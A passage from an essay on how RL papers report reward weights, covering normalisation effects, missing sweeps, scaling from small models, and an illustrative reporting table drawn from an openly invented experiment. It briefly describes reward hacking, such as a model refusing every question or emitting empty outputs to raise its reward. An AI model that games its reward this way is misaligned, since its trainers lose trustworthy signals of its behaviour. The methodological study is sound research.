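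A developer can weaken a reward in this way without changing its weight. Suppose the training algorithm normalises the total reward, and the new signal varies as much as the primary one but is uncorrelated with it. Adding the new signal lowers the primary reward's effective weight from 1 to 1/√2, or 0.71. If the new signal varies twice as much, the effective weight falls to 0.45. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for GPT-4o.

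OpenAI's account is credible evidence that a reward term can affect a deployed model, but it cannot isolate the effect of the term's weight. Any difference between the model before and after an update also reflects every other change in the update and run-to-run variation. Isolating the weight's effect would require training models with different weights on the new signal and repeating some of the runs.

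### Why papers report so little

Developers report practices that make a systematic sweep of reward weights less likely. Some tune weights informally. Joarder and colleagues describe their equal weights as set "empirically", and the developers of *MENTOR*, the tool-use model discussed earlier, adjusted weights while watching training. Others reuse earlier settings. *ConRub-Med* and *Read Before You Use* both base their length penalties on an earlier recipe, DAPO, and Liu and colleagues took their tool-calling settings from another, ToolRL. Developers may see no need to test a number that worked for someone else, although that motive is an inference.

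Papers including *R1-Searcher* and *DeepSeek-R1* report changing reward weights partway through training. This complicates a sweep over weights because the timing of each change becomes another setting to vary. That may discourage developers from reporting sensitivity, though this is an inference.

Limited computing time clearly restricts some experiments. Joarder and colleagues ended their comparison of seven-billion-parameter models at step 240 because of a 12-hour limit on computing time. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model without the stabiliser had started its final collapse at about that step, so a slightly longer comparison could have been informative. But computing time is a weaker explanation for why some other experiments were small. Gao and colleagues needed about six hours on one GPU per task, so testing five sets of weights with three seeds each on one task would have taken about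 90 GPU-hours.

Repeating runs takes more compute than testing extra weights. Verma notes that many published gains are about two percentage points. He calculates that confirming a gain of that size takes roughly 100 runs per setting, and notes that almost nobody does that many.

Selective reporting has a long history in reinforcement learning. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes a review in which every deep reinforcement-learning paper used five seeds or fewer, and adds that some papers averaged only their best runs. This evidence doesn't establish why, but pressure to present clean results is a plausible motive, because a sweep can reveal that a method works only in a narrow range.

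Review can also encourage disclosure. *OpenJarvis* reports its tests of weights and seeds because reviewers "may reasonably ask" whether favourable settings explain its gains. It describes its default weights as a non-extreme choice rather than a tuned optimum.

Secrecy and page limits are the most speculative explanations for leaving out a sweep. Commercial laboratories have an obvious reason to keep training details private, but none of the developers discussed here cites secrecy. Page limits can keep a sweep out of the main text, but papers routinely put such results in an appendix.

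### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

Developers of the largest models can reasonably object that full sweeps require too much compute. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 10,400 steps of 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million outputs. At that scale, the 24-run plan described earlier would require about 128 million.

A partial sweep can take much less compute if the reward term applies only late in training. DeepSeek's preference reward was active for the last 400 steps of its stage, so runs with different weights could share all training before that point. Eight 400-step runs would total 3,200 steps, less than a third of the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run. This sweep would test the weight from only one starting checkpoint and would miss any variation that arises earlier in training.

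The other option is to run the sweep on a smaller model. Joarder and colleagues provide a limited test of this, having trained models of several sizes on the confidence reward alone. All three Qwen2.5 models ended with a GSM8K accuracy of 0%, so a developer who tested only the smallest would have correctly expected the largest to fail. But the models did not fail in order of size. At step 160, accuracy was 22.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 73.3% for the three-billion one and 0% for the seven-billion one. A developer who stopped training the middle model at that step could have concluded that the reward was reasonably safe.

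The model's family may matter as much as its size. Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model close in size to the smallest one, still had 81% of its peak GSM8K accuracy when its run ended at step 200, though it might have collapsed later. These are single runs that compare a reward with and without a second term, so they cannot show whether a transition occurs at the same weight in small and large models.

There is good reason to expect that a weight chosen for a small model often won't suit a larger one. The break-even penalty for wrong answers, discussed earlier, is 1 for a small model that is right half the time and 9 for a large model that is right 90% of the time. At a penalty of 4, refusing every question would raise the small model's reward and lower the large model's.

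Sweeps on small models are more useful for identifying possible failures than for choosing a larger model's reward weight. A developer could use them to decide which behaviours to monitor, then recalculate the relevant tie or break-even weight from the large model's outputs and do a few full-scale runs near that value.

Small experiments also make thorough reporting easier. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of reward hacking, ran every experiment on ordinary processors. It tested a grid of learning rates with ten seeds per setting, plotted each seed's results, and released its code and raw result files. The experiments are very different from frontier training, but other researchers can check whether the conclusions depend on particular runs.

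### A minimum report

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) sets out reporting requirements that apply well to reward weights. It treats the training seed, not the test prompt, as the experimental unit. It requires researchers to choose settings and stopping rules without looking at the final outcomes, and to report actual values instead of just completing a checklist.

A minimal report on reward weights can fit in one table. The entries below are for the invented invoice experiment, and the sweep results come from its 24 runs. The training settings and final behaviour measures are also invented.

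| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reward | Share of ten fields correct − w₁ × (1 if the output breaks the schema, otherwise 0) − w₂ × (tokens / 200) |
| Final weights | w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.2, constant throughout training |
| Algorithm | GRPO with groups of 16; terms added before group normalisation, including division by the standard deviation |
| Drift and duration | β = 0.01; reference model never replaced; 600 steps |
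| Weights tried | w₁ = 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, with one run each (8 runs); then 0.7, 1, 1.4 and 2, with three new runs each (12 runs); then 0.5 in the final test (4 runs) |
| Rule for choosing w₁ | Half the lowest weight at which any run collapsed; rule set before the sweep |
| Definition of collapse | More than half of outputs are empty objects at each of the last three checkpoints |
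| Collapsed runs | 9 of 24, all at w₁ = 1 or higher |
| Final test | Four new seeds and new invoices at w₁ = 0.5; last checkpoint used |
| Fields correct | 78%, 79%, 81% and 82%; mean 80%, 95% interval 77% to 83% |
| Other behaviour | Schema violations 5% to 7%; empty objects 1% to 3%; mean length 96 to 103 tokens |
| Collapse at the final weight | 0 of 4 in the final test; compatible with a true rate of up to 53% |
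| Discarded or repeated runs | None |
| Not tested | Longer training; other values of w₂, β or the learning rate; other models |

A developer who has not run a sweep can still fill in most of these rows, and "no other weights tried, one run" is a useful entry. Joarder and colleagues reported almost exactly that in two sentences.
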